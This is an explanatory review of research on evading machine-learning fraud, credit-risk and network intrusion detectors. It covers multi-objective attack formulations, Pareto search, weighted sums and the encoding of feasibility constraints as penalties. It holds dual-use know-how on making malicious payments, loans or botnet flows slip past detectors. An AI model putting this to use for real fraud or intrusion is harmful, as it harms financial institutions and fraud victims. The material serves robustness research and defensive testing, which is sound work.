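# Multi-objective adversarial attacks and feasibility constraints in fraud and intrusion detection

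## Detectors, evasion and the three demands on an attack

Banks, payment companies and network operators use machine-learning classifiers to pick out a few harmful records among many ordinary ones. A fraud detector scores payments, a credit-risk detector scores loans by how likely the borrower is to default, and a network intrusion detector scores flows, which are summaries of the packets two machines exchange. People who commit fraud or run botnets (networks of hijacked computers) have a reason to alter their records until a detector lets them through. Researchers build such attacks too, to test detectors and make them more robust. Their methods come largely from work on image classifiers, and much of the difficulty in adapting them is that payments, loans and flows must obey rules that images do not.

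### From a record to a decision

A detector does not usually work on the payment or the packets themselves. Software first computes a fixed list of numbers, the features: for a payment, perhaps the amount, the hour and the number of payments from the same card that day. The classifier turns this list into one score, and the operator chooses a threshold. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, write this in a compact notation. An object z becomes a feature vector x = φ(z), the classifier computes a score h(x), and the decision is

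H(x) = 1 (malicious) if h(x) ≥ t, otherwise H(x) = 0 (harmless),

where t is the threshold.

*Transaction risk prevention*, the payment company Stripe's documentation for its fraud product Radar, describes a detector of this kind in daily use. Radar combines hundreds of risk factors into a score from 0 to 99 and by default blocks payments that score 75 or more. Payments that score from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk but go through, and merchants on some plans can review them by hand. A fraudulent payment that scores 76 therefore needs to lose only two points to avoid the block.

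Many detectors are tree ensembles. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial detectors, includes the tree-based model XGBoost because gradient-boosted trees remain common in production. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is above 212 euros, to reach a number, and the ensemble combines the numbers from all its trees into a score. The score therefore changes in steps. Raising an amount from 150 to 151 euros usually leaves it unchanged, but raising the amount from 212 to 213 can make it jump.

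Many attacks follow the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each feature. A neural network has a usable gradient, but a tree ensemble's slope is zero where the score is flat and undefined where it jumps, so it gives the attacker no direction. Surviving a gradient attack therefore does not show that a tree model is robust, and Zeng and colleagues judge XGBoost mainly by attacks that need only its outputs.

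### Evasion and what the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates evasion from poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Poisoning tampers with a model during training, whereas evasion alters only the input to a trained model. The altered input is called an adversarial example. An attacker evading a fraud or intrusion detector wants it to classify malicious input as harmless. The systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fraudulent payment that passes as legitimate once its amount is changed from 100 to 101 euros.

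Attacks differ in how much they assume the attacker knows:

- White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. The attacker can compute gradients where they exist. NIST defends this strong assumption as a test against the worst case.
- Black-box access means that the attacker can at most submit records and observe the answers. A score-based attack uses the numerical score, a decision-based attack only the final label. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the result transfers to the real detector.
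- Grey-box access covers the ground between: the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or know which features the detector uses.

Papers use the labels black-box, grey-box and white-box inconsistently. Simonetto and colleagues call their search attack, MoEvA2, grey-box. It needs scores, the feature list and the rules that records obey, but no gradients. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which shares four authors with the MoEvA2 paper, lists the attack as black-box. The review classifies 32 of its 61 attacks as black-box, 23 as white-box and 6 as grey-box.

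Real attackers may use much simpler methods than these. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation. Optimised attacks are better evidence of what a capable attacker could achieve than of what fraudsters currently do.

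### The size of a change

Perturbation size is the distance between the original record and the altered one. Take a payment with three features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: an amount of 500 euros on a scale up to 1,000, 5 payments in the past day on a scale up to 25, and an account age of 8 years on a scale up to 10. The feature vector is (0.50, 0.20, 0.80). Suppose the attacker raises the amount to 560 euros and makes 3 payments instead of 5. The change δ is (0.06, −0.08, 0), and three norms measure it differently:

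- L0 counts the features that changed, here 2.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, 0.08.

Two other changes to the same payment show how far the choice of norm matters.

| Change (amount, payments, account age) | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.06, −0.08, 0) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| (0.10, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
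| (0.08, −0.08, 0.08) | 3 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

An L-infinity limit of 0.08 allows the first and third changes but not the second, while an L0 limit of 1 allows only the second. Published attacks use different norms. Simonetto and colleagues use L2 because their records mix binary, whole-number and continuous features, while Zeng and colleagues use an L-infinity limit of 0.1. Success rates measured under these different limits are not comparable.

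The third row also makes the account nearly ten months older, which an attacker cannot do on the day of the payment. Account age is not a mutable feature, meaning one the attacker can change, and no norm takes this into account. Carlini and Wagner built image attacks for all three norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and cautioned that no distance perfectly measures similarity to the human eye. Distances are even less adequate for tables, where visual similarity is not the relevant test.

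### Feature space and problem space

A feature-space attack changes the numbers that the detector reads, while a problem-space attack changes the actual payment, packets or file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this distinction and applies it to Android malware. The mapping φ from objects to feature vectors usually can't be inverted, because different objects may share one vector and many vectors correspond to no object.

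A detector might describe a flow with three features: packet count, total bytes and mean packet size. An attacker can lower the mean by sending extra small packets, but these also raise the count and the total. Pierazzi and colleagues call features changed in this unplanned way side-effect features. A feature-space attack that lowers the mean but leaves the other two unchanged produces a vector that no real flow could have.

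Working in problem space avoids this by construction, but Simonetto and colleagues point out that each domain needs its own set of transformations, and that changing and checking real objects takes more computation than changing vectors. Most work on tabular data therefore stays in feature space and adds rules. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors, keeps every feature non-negative and packet and byte counts whole, caps retransmitted bytes at total bytes, and leaves the protocol fields unchanged. According to the study, even these rules do not guarantee that an attacker could produce the flow.

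Some recent work omits feasibility constraints. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked pretrained models that classify network flows from labelled examples supplied at prediction time. They let the attack change every feature, so they present the result as a weakness of the model, not as proof that the altered traffic could exist.

### Why an altered record may be impossible

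An image is a grid of pixels, each with a value from 0 to 255, and no rule ties one pixel to the next. Shift a few hundred of them by a unit or two and the result is still an image, usually one that looks the same. Three public datasets that recur in this research behave otherwise:

- LCLD, the Lending Club Loan Data, holds loans from a peer-to-peer lender, about 1.34 million in the version that Zeng and colleagues use, of which 20% fall in the default class.
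- CTU-13 mixes legitimate and botnet flows from a university campus.
- IEEE-CIS holds 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent.

Simonetto and colleagues describe the LCLD records as credit requests that the lender may accept or reject. But in *TabularBench*, a later benchmark, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) state that every record is a loan the lender approved. Evasion on LCLD is therefore best understood as making a loan that will default look like one that will not.

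In a loan record a formula fixes the monthly instalment I once the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T are known:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14 dollars. Raising the amount by 1% without changing anything else makes the record wrong, because the instalment should now be 335.46 dollars. The change is tiny by any norm, but no correctly working loan system would produce the record.

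Categories become invalid even more easily. A table commonly stores a category as a row of zeros with a single one, and a pixel-style change can turn the one into 0.93 and a neighbouring zero into 0.07. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, count a record as invalid if it has such fractional values, two active categories, or none.

Simonetto and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack from image research against a neural network trained on network flows from CTU-13. The attack evaded the detector on all 389 botnet records tested, but none of the altered records satisfied the constraints. Such an attack may fail in practice because, as Zeng and colleagues note, a system can reject an invalid record before the model scores it.

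### The three demands

An attack that starts from a malicious record x and ends at x′ therefore has to meet three conditions together:

1. It evades: h(x′) < t.
2. It changes little: the distance between x′ and x is at most a limit ε.
3. It is feasible: x′ satisfies every domain constraint.

Dropping any one of the three demands makes the problem trivial or pointless. Without the first, the attacker can submit the original record, which is feasible and unchanged. Without the second, the attacker can replace the botnet flow with ordinary web browsing, which evades the detector but does no harm. The blog post *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models* gives a cruder example, in which a payment of 500 becomes one of 999,999,999. The database accepts it and the model might pass it, but auditors would catch it at once. Without the third, the attack produces the CTU-13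 result above.

The second demand has the weakest justification. Unlike a small change to an image, a small change to a tabular record may alter both its appearance and its meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed, which is an L0 change of 1 but alters the whole case. They also report the view that any feasible record that gets the attacker what they want is a real threat, however much it differs from the original. A distance limit is best treated as a rough proxy for the attacker's effort, cost and risk of attracting attention.

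The demands also conflict. A larger change can lower the score further, but each constraint rules out some changes. One candidate may be closer to the original while another has a lower score, so some attacks compare candidates by Pareto dominance, in which one candidate beats another only if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one.

### What published attacks take into account

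Dyrmishi and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2025 and found 53 studies that propose or apply attacks on models for tabular data. Nineteen concern cybersecurity and five concern finance. Most of the others present their methods as general. They checked each study against eight practical considerations.

| Consideration | What counts as addressing it | Studies (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
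| Efficacy | Measures how often the attack succeeds | 53 |
| Feasibility | Enforces realistic constraints | 44 |
| Dataset suitability | Uses several datasets, or justifies one, to fit the threat | 30 |
| Defences | Tests the attack against at least one defence | 19 |
| Efficiency | Measures or reduces running time or queries | 18 |
| Transfer | Tests the examples on other models | 15 |
| Plausibility | Checks whether the record looks realistic | 11 |
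| Semantic preservation | Checks that the record keeps its meaning | 6 |

The feasibility figure makes the field look better than it is, because a study counts if it enforces any kind of constraint. Only 13 of the 53 combine all three kinds that the review distinguishes: fields the attacker cannot change, valid types and ranges, and relations between features. Studies leave out relations, such as the instalment formula, more often than the other two kinds; 28 include them.

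The low figure for semantic preservation partly reflects some researchers' doubt that the idea suits tabular data at all. No such doubt explains the low figure for transfer. Many detectors are built from trees, so testing an attack on a single neural network does not show whether its examples would get past the model that a bank actually runs.

The review excluded papers mainly about defence, so the figure of 19 counts only attack studies that tested their method on a defended model. Of those, 15 tested only one defence. The remaining 34 studies in the review report success rates against undefended detectors.

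## Several goals in one optimisation problem

An attack algorithm has to compare candidate records x′ on three numbers, one for each demand: the score h(x′), the distance ‖x′ − x‖ and the violation v(x′). The attacker wants all three to be low. A penalty function measures the violation; it is zero when a constraint holds and grows with the size of the breach. In the loan example above, the instalment was 3.32 dollars too low, so the violation before any scaling is 3.32.

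Take five invented candidates for one fraudulent payment, with a threshold of 0.5, so that a payment evades when its score is below 0.5.

| Candidate | Score | Distance | Violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | The original payment, blocked |
| B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | Feasible but blocked |
| C | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | Feasible, and evades |
| D | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.4 | Low score, but could not exist |
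| E | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | Feasible but just blocked |

Only C succeeds. Whether an attack returns C depends on how its designer combines the three numbers.

### Minimising one number and limiting the others

One long-standing formulation looks for the smallest change that evades:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to h(x′) < t and v(x′) = 0.

Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, trace the image version to Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the nearest image to which a network gives a chosen wrong label. The designer picks a norm but sets no distance limit. The solution is a single record, and its distance shows how much that payment must change to evade the detector. Here the solution is C, at a distance of 0.25. Without the condition on v, it would be D, at 0.15, and the detector would look easier to evade than it is.

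The other common formulation fixes the budget ε and pushes the score as low as possible:

minimise h(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and v(x′) = 0.

Papers on neural networks usually write the attack as maximising the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as finding the perturbation δ in an admissible set Δ that maximises ℓ(f(x + δ), y), where ℓ is the loss, f the model, x the original record and y its true label. Domain constraints make Δ smaller. The attack returns the lowest-scoring record within the budget ε, but that record may still be blocked. With ε = 0.10 the attack returns record B, which is blocked, and with ε = 0.25 it returns record C.

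In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient attacks on image classifiers, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) derive both formulations from one problem with two objectives, the loss and the size of the change. They point out that results for the two are hard to compare, because fixed-budget papers report the success rate at one ε, while smallest-change papers report the mean or median distance. Suppose the smallest evading changes for five records are 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.35. The median is 0.12, and the success rate is 40% at ε = 0.10 and 80% at ε = 0.20. A reader can calculate the success rate at any budget from the five distances, but a single run at ε = 0.10 gives only the 40% figure.

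Comparing attacks at a single perturbation budget can also mislead. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied image attacks that transfer from one model to others. At the usual budget of 16/255, attacks with higher success rates leave more visible marks, so success and invisibility seem to conflict. They then varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates. The stronger attacks scored better on almost every measure of image quality, because they needed a smaller budget to reach the same success rate.

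Both formulations are examples of the epsilon-constraint method, which minimises one objective and sets limits on the others. Solving the problem again with a different limit gives another point on the trade-off between the objectives.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum adds the three numbers together:

minimise w₁ · h(x′) + w₂ · ‖x′ − x‖ + w₃ · v(x′).

This removes the conditions on score and violation, so that ordinary gradient methods apply wherever the terms have usable gradients. The best-known example is the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Its L2 version minimises

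‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ k of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₖ, −κ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw output for class i, and k is the class the attacker wants. The term f is positive while another class has a higher output than k. It stops falling once the output for k exceeds all others by at least the margin κ, after which only reducing the distance can lower the objective. For a detector with one score, the corresponding term would be max(h(x′) − t, −κ).

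The constant c sets how much evasion counts relative to distance. If c is too small, the optimal solution leaves the image almost unchanged. If it is too large, the attack evades with a bigger change than it needed. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that still succeeds. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) instead uses one constant for a whole dataset and model, chosen to keep the total change small while the error rate stays above 99%. This is faster, but the constant is no longer tuned to each record.

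A third term makes the choice harder. The totals for the five payments are:

| Weights (score, distance, violation) | A | B | C | D | E | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | B |
| (2, 1, 1) | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.30 | D |
| (2, 1, 10) | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 4.55 | 1.30 | C |

Equal weights select B, which does not evade. Doubling the score weight selects D, which is infeasible but has a score low enough to outweigh its violation. Only the third setting selects C. With the distance weight held at 1, C beats B when the score weight is above 1.5, and beats D when the violation weight is above 0.25 plus 0.625 times the score weight. Raising the score weight to 10 to ensure evasion therefore requires a violation weight above 6.5. These limits cannot be calculated before seeing the candidates. They also depend on units, since a violation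 of 3.32 in dollars becomes 332 in cents. Weighted sums are still used, for example in an attack on a bank's overdraft system described below.

The weights can also change during the search. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest L2 change that evades detection and satisfies the constraints, using an augmented Lagrangian. This is a weighted sum in which the evasion condition and each constraint have two weights, one on the violation and one on its square. After each step, the first weight rises in proportion to the remaining violation. At intervals, the algorithm also multiplies the second weight for each condition that is still violated, up to a cap. The user no longer sets a weight for each goal, but still has to choose the multiplier, the interval and the cap.

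Nishad and colleagues compared this attack with the evolutionary attack MoEvA2 on neural networks, using an L2 limit of 0.4. They first gave both attacks 300 iterations and let MoEvA2 create 32 new candidates per iteration. They then raised these numbers to 625 and 320.

| Success rate | Adaptive weights | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD), small search | 45.2% | 19.4% |
| Loans (LCLD), large search | 56.6% | 69.4% |
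| Network traffic, small search | 83.8% | 63.4% |
| Network traffic, large search | 94.4% | 95.6% |

The ranking depends on how much computation MoEvA2 gets. In the large search on LCLD, each MoEvA2 iteration took about 2 seconds, compared with a third of a second for the gradient method. But the gradient method needs a differentiable model, so it cannot attack a tree ensemble directly.

### Pareto dominance and the front

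Pareto optimisation keeps the objectives separate. When all objectives f₁, …, fₘ are to be minimised, candidate a dominates candidate b if fᵢ(a) ≤ fᵢ(b) for every i and fᵢ(a) < fᵢ(b) for at least one i. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

C dominates E because C has a lower score and distance than E and the same violation. No other pair among the five has this relation. B is closer to the original than C but scores higher, and D has the lowest score but is the only one with a violation. The front is therefore A, B, C and D.

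The search needs no weights and returns a set of records instead of one. For Dong and colleagues, the advantage is having several trade-offs to choose from without committing to one formula in advance. However, somebody has to choose from the set afterwards, and much of it may be useless. In the example, three of the four candidates on the front fail as attacks. One of the three is the original payment, which always stays on the front because no altered record can match its distance of zero.

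MoEvA2 handles this by adding a success condition to each objective. Simonetto and colleagues minimise the score, the distance and the total violation, and count a candidate as a success only if it meets all three conditions. The objectives guide the search through non-dominated sorting, which a later section explains, and the conditions are applied at the end. An evaluator can therefore check the same final set against several values of t and ε. At ε = 0.20, for instance, none of the five payments succeeds.

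Dominance also becomes less useful for ranking candidates as objectives are added. The five payments have a strict order from D to A when ranked by score alone. With three objectives, dominance ranks only one pair, so the search needs another rule to decide which of the remaining candidates to keep.

### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Suppose that two objectives, both minimised, leave three candidates: (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. Now give the first objective weight w and the second weight 1 − w. The totals are

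- 1 − w for (0, 1),
- 0.6 for (0.6, 0.6),
- w for (1, 0).

Either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5, so one of the two extremes always scores below 0.6 and no choice of weights returns the compromise. Geometrically, minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards the origin and returning the last point it touches. The middle point is farther from the origin than the line joining the two extremes, so the sliding line never touches it last. A middle point at (0.4, 0.4) would be closer to the origin than that line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

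Two other methods easily find the middle point. One minimises the first objective while limiting the second to at most 0.7, which rules out (0, 1) and returns (0.6, 0.6). The other minimises the largest weighted objective instead of the sum. With equal weights of 0.5, the largest terms for the three points are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, so this method also returns (0.6, 0.6). *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono, 2020) uses this second method, known as the Tchebycheff approach, with many weight vectors at once to spread its candidates along the front.

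Weighted sums suffice when the objectives and the set of allowed changes are all convex. A function is convex, roughly, if it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. *Learning to Attack* (2026), a paper on attacks against systems that learn from feedback, relies on the fact that when all objectives are convex, every Pareto-optimal solution minimises some weighted sum. Attacks on detectors for tabular data rarely meet these conditions. A tree ensemble's score moves in steps, a neural network's score has many dips, and categories and whole numbers leave gaps between the allowed records. How much of the front a weighted sum misses has to be measured case by case, but a feasible evasion may still exist even if an attack has tried many weights and failed.

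### Whether feasibility is an objective

A payment that narrowly violates a feasibility constraint is no more useful to an attacker than one that violates it by a wide margin. This is a reason to treat feasibility as a hard constraint rather than an objective to trade off against the score. That would exclude D from the front.

A search that only classifies candidates as feasible or infeasible, however, cannot measure whether it is getting closer to feasibility. Suppose an algorithm keeps D for a while, then repairs its violation, which worsens its score and distance, and arrives at (0.40, 0.20, 0). This new payment would dominate C, but an algorithm that had discarded D at once would have had to find it another way. Simonetto and colleagues also tried ignoring the constraints during the attack and correcting the result afterwards with a mathematical solver. On the CTU-13 botnet flows, the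 solver produced feasible records in every case, but none of them still evaded detection, so the constraints have to influence the search while it runs.

Constraints can guide the search without becoming an objective. Suzuki and colleagues' algorithm compares candidates using three rules: a feasible candidate beats an infeasible one, the smaller violation wins between two infeasible ones, and the objectives decide only between two feasible ones. The size of the violation still guides the search, but D would lose to every other candidate in the table, including the untouched original. This keeps the search from favouring infeasible records that score well on the objectives, but also makes it less likely to pass through infeasible records on the way to a good one. MoEvA2 instead treats violation as a full objective. To offset some of the risk, it starts from copies of the original record, which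 already satisfies every constraint. Its designers report that this worked better than starting from random records.

Evasion has much the same structure. An attack succeeds only if its score is below t, and the exact score guides the search. But a score well below t still has some value, because it leaves a margin if the operator lowers the threshold or retrains the model, whereas a violation of zero cannot be improved. It therefore makes sense to minimise violation during the search but require zero in the result, and to count D as a failure however low its score.

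### Multi-objective attacks on images

Researchers developed multi-objective attacks largely on images, where feasibility hardly matters and the main conflict is between fooling the classifier and staying inconspicuous. Suzuki and colleagues knew of no earlier attack that kept these goals separate. In one experiment on a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a frog, they required the classifier's probability for "frog" to fall below 0.2 and minimised both the number of changed pixels and the total amount of change. After 1,000 generations with a population of 500, the front held images with 15 to more than 400 changed pixels. These images lie between the results of attacks that change a handful of pixels strongly and those of gradient attacks that change every pixel slightly. The front came from a single picture, and Suzuki and colleagues do not claim that the front is optimal.

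They also added an objective that neither standard formulation includes. To fool the classifier even when the frog was rotated, they minimised the classifier's average probability for "frog" over many angles. They minimised the standard deviation separately, since the average can be low even if the classifier is right at a few angles. For the resulting image, the probability stayed below 6% at all nine angles they list, from −60 to 60 degrees.

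Later attacks changed the objectives or how they were ranked. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) used three objectives and addressed the size of the search, since a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values to adjust. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) searched for sequences of ordinary photo filters and optimised both the success rate and the detection rate. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (Williams, 2023) moved away from plain dominance and used a rule that compares the loss first and the L2 norm second. This suits an attacker who gains nothing from keeping the change small unless the attack works.

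Some researchers have concluded that the second objective is unnecessary. *Deep Learning Security Breach by Evolutionary Universal Perturbation Attack (EUPA)* (Gupta, Khosravy and colleagues, 2024) evolved universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to many images. It compared a Pareto version, which maximised errors and minimised visibility, with one that only maximised errors while keeping each pixel's change within bounds, and favoured the constrained version. A follow-up that shares three authors with it, *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, January 2026), defends the same choice. It argues that making a pattern fainter gains nothing once it is faint enough, and that a limit on visibility lets the search concentrate on a smaller region. For fraud and intrusion detectors, this reasoning holds only if the evaluator can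 justify a particular limit ε, which is harder for a payment than for an image.

Wang and colleagues did not use a strict limit. Their algorithm maximises

Γ(Δ) − λ · max(0, ‖Δ‖ − ε),

where Δ is now the pattern itself, Γ the rate of misclassification and λ a fixed weight. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows outside it, and ε shrinks from 85 to 35 as the search goes on. The formula thus combines a limit with a weighted sum, and λ still has to be chosen.

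| Attack on GoogLeNet | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean squared pixel change | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack | 0.698 | 0.446 | 393.59 | 1,408 |
| 2026 attack | 0.698 | 0.406 | under 50 | 64 |

The same pattern, evolved only on GoogLeNet, also cut the accuracy of two other image classifiers, ResNet-50 from 0.761 to 0.309 and ViT-B/16 from 0.811 to 0.582.

These numbers do not show whether Pareto or constrained search works better, because Wang and colleagues did not run a Pareto version of their own. Besides the penalty, they changed how the algorithm encodes perturbations, how often it mutates them and whether the best candidate automatically survives, so any of these changes could explain the gain over the 2024 attack. They rely on the 2024 experiments for the claim that the constrained version is better, and one sentence in their paper misreports that result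 by calling the Pareto version more efficient.

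## Turning real-world feasibility into formulas

The violation v(x′) is only as good as the rules behind it. A program can check that a number lies within a range or that two columns agree, but not whether a loan or a network flow looks real. In *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (2024), a doctoral thesis prepared with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, Simonetto identifies two sources of checkable rules. Some come from the object itself, such as the rule that a valid transaction has a positive amount. Others come from the software that computes the features. For example, if one column holds the smallest transaction in a customer's recent history and another holds the average, the smallest cannot exceed the average.

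### Mutability, structure and relations

In their review, Dyrmishi and colleagues sort domain constraints into three types and count how many of the 53 studies enforce each.

| Type | What it governs | Fraud example | Network example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutability | Which features the attacker can change | The age of the account stays as it is | The number of connections cannot fall | 33 |
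| Structure | The type, range and encoding of one feature | The amount is positive | A flow is TCP or UDP, not half of each | 38 |
| Relations | Several features together | The smallest past payment is at most the average | Only TCP flows carry TCP flags | 28 |

Besides the thirteen studies that enforce all three types, five enforce only structure and another five only relations.

An attack satisfies mutability constraints by leaving immutable features unchanged. Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 of the 47 features in the Lending Club loan dataset (LCLD) as immutable because the lender controls them. In the botnet dataset CTU-13, they treat 324 of the 756 features as immutable. For other features, mutability depends on the attacker, since a fraudster who cannot make an account older may be able to buy an old one.

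Structural constraints are the most common type, probably because the same few checks work for any table. The loan dataset has 94 of them, a lower and an upper bound for each of its 47 features. Relations require more domain knowledge. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a UDP flow with a TCP flag, which would violate the network protocol. Simonetto and colleagues found ten relations in the loan data, seven of them non-linear, and 360 in CTU-13, 34 of them non-linear.

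### A grammar for constraints

To use one attack on loans, botnets and phishing pages alike, Simonetto and colleagues defined a small language in which the user writes the rules:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⋈ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

The vertical bars separate alternatives. A constraint ω is two constraints joined by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), a comparison of two numbers, or a list of permitted values for a feature. The symbol ⋈ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. A number ψ is a constant c, the value of a feature f in the altered record, the value xᵢ of a feature in the original record, or the result of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two such numbers.

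The language can refer to the original record, so it can also express mutability constraints. The constraint f = xᵢ keeps a feature at its original value, and f ≥ xᵢ prevents it from decreasing, as the connection count in CTU-13 requires.

The language has no "if … then", but the user can rewrite "if A then B" as "not A, or B". Suppose that a flow has two columns, ssh and tcp, each 0 or 1. The remote-login service SSH runs over TCP, so the rule is

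(ssh = 0) ∨ (tcp = 1).

Powers are also missing, although the loan instalment formula contains (1 + R)^T. For a fixed term such as 36 months, the user can write the power as a product of 36 equal factors and join the formulas for the different terms with "or".

### From formulas to penalties

To guide the search, Simonetto and colleagues translate each formula into a penalty function:

| Constraint | Penalty |
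|---|---|
| ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | Sum of the two penalties |
| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | The smaller of the two penalties |
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ), with τ a tiny number |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | \|ψ₁ − ψ₂\| |
| f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ} | Distance from f to the nearest permitted value |

Penalties are never negative, so their sum is zero only when every penalty is zero, which matches "and". Their minimum is zero when at least one penalty is zero, which matches "or". For an inequality, the positive part, max(0, …), counts only the amount by which a record violates it. For example, the smallest past payment cannot exceed the average, so a smallest payment of 40 euros and an average of 35 give a penalty of 5. If the smallest payment is 20 euros, the penalty is 0, not −15.

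The SSH rule becomes min(|ssh − 0|, |tcp − 1|). An SSH flow over UDP has ssh = 1 and tcp = 0, so its penalty is 1. If a search moves the record partway, to ssh = 0.3 and tcp = 0.6, the penalty falls to min(0.3, 0.4) = 0.3. The record still could not exist, but it is closer to obeying the rule, and lowering ssh to 0 would now take a smaller change than raising tcp to 1.

The violation v(x′) is the unweighted sum of the penalties for all constraints, so a rule that the user enters twice counts twice, and a rule with large numbers can outweigh the others.

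### The loan example

The loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,500 dollars to make the loan look safer and leaves the other columns unchanged, the formula gives an instalment of 315.54 dollars. The penalty for the equality is the difference between the two instalments, about 16.61 dollars before rounding.

Repair removes the violation by overwriting a feature, and the obvious repair sets the instalment to 315.54 dollars. The formula itself does not dictate that choice:

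- Restoring the amount to 10,000 dollars also works, but undoes the attack.
- Keeping both the new amount and the old instalment would need a term of 33.86 months, which breaks the rule that terms are whole numbers.
- Changing the interest rate to about 1.30% a month would also balance the formula, but the lender sets the rate.

The designer has to decide which column to change to repair the record. The detector also uses the instalment, so the repaired record must be scored again and may no longer evade detection. Some gradient attacks therefore repair the record after every step, as a later section explains.

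Rounding causes a smaller problem. The exact instalment is 315.5359 dollars, but a lender stores 315.54, so even a genuine loan has a penalty of about 0.4 cents. An equality constraint without a tolerance would reject nearly every real record.

Units matter as soon as a second rule enters the sum. Imagine another altered loan with a correct instalment but with two terms, 36 and 60 months, active at once. The rule that exactly one term is active gives a penalty of |1 + 1 − 1| = 1. How the two faulty records compare depends entirely on how the program measures the instalment:

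| Unit for the instalment | Wrong instalment | Two active terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cents | 1,661 | 1 |
| Dollars | 16.61 | 1 |
| Share of the correct instalment | 0.053 | 1 |
| Share of an assumed 1,500-dollar range | 0.011 | 1 |

The wrong instalment looks almost 17 times worse than the double term when measured in dollars, but about 90 times milder when measured as a share of the range. A search that minimises the total would therefore keep different candidates depending on the measure. Simonetto and colleagues assume features scaled from 0 to 1, so it does not matter whether the lender records dollars or cents. However, the instalment formula holds only in the original units, so a program has to convert the values back, apply the formula and then scale the difference.

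Common scaling does not settle which fault is worse. It only keeps one rule from dominating the search by accident.

AURORA, the evaluation tool from Silva and colleagues, multiplies an attack's success rate by a factor that shrinks once records lie beyond a distance threshold, where invalid categories add extra distance. The factor never reaches zero, so an impossible record can still count against the detector. This makes the result harder to interpret than a joint success rate, because many impossible records can have the same effect as a few possible ones.

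### Where the rules come from

Among the studies that enforce relations, Dyrmishi and colleagues count 19 that state them explicitly. In 14 of these, researchers wrote the rules from domain knowledge, and in the other five an algorithm extracted them from data. Thirteen studies leave the relations implicit, mostly by training a generative model to imitate real records. Some studies use both explicit and implicit relations.

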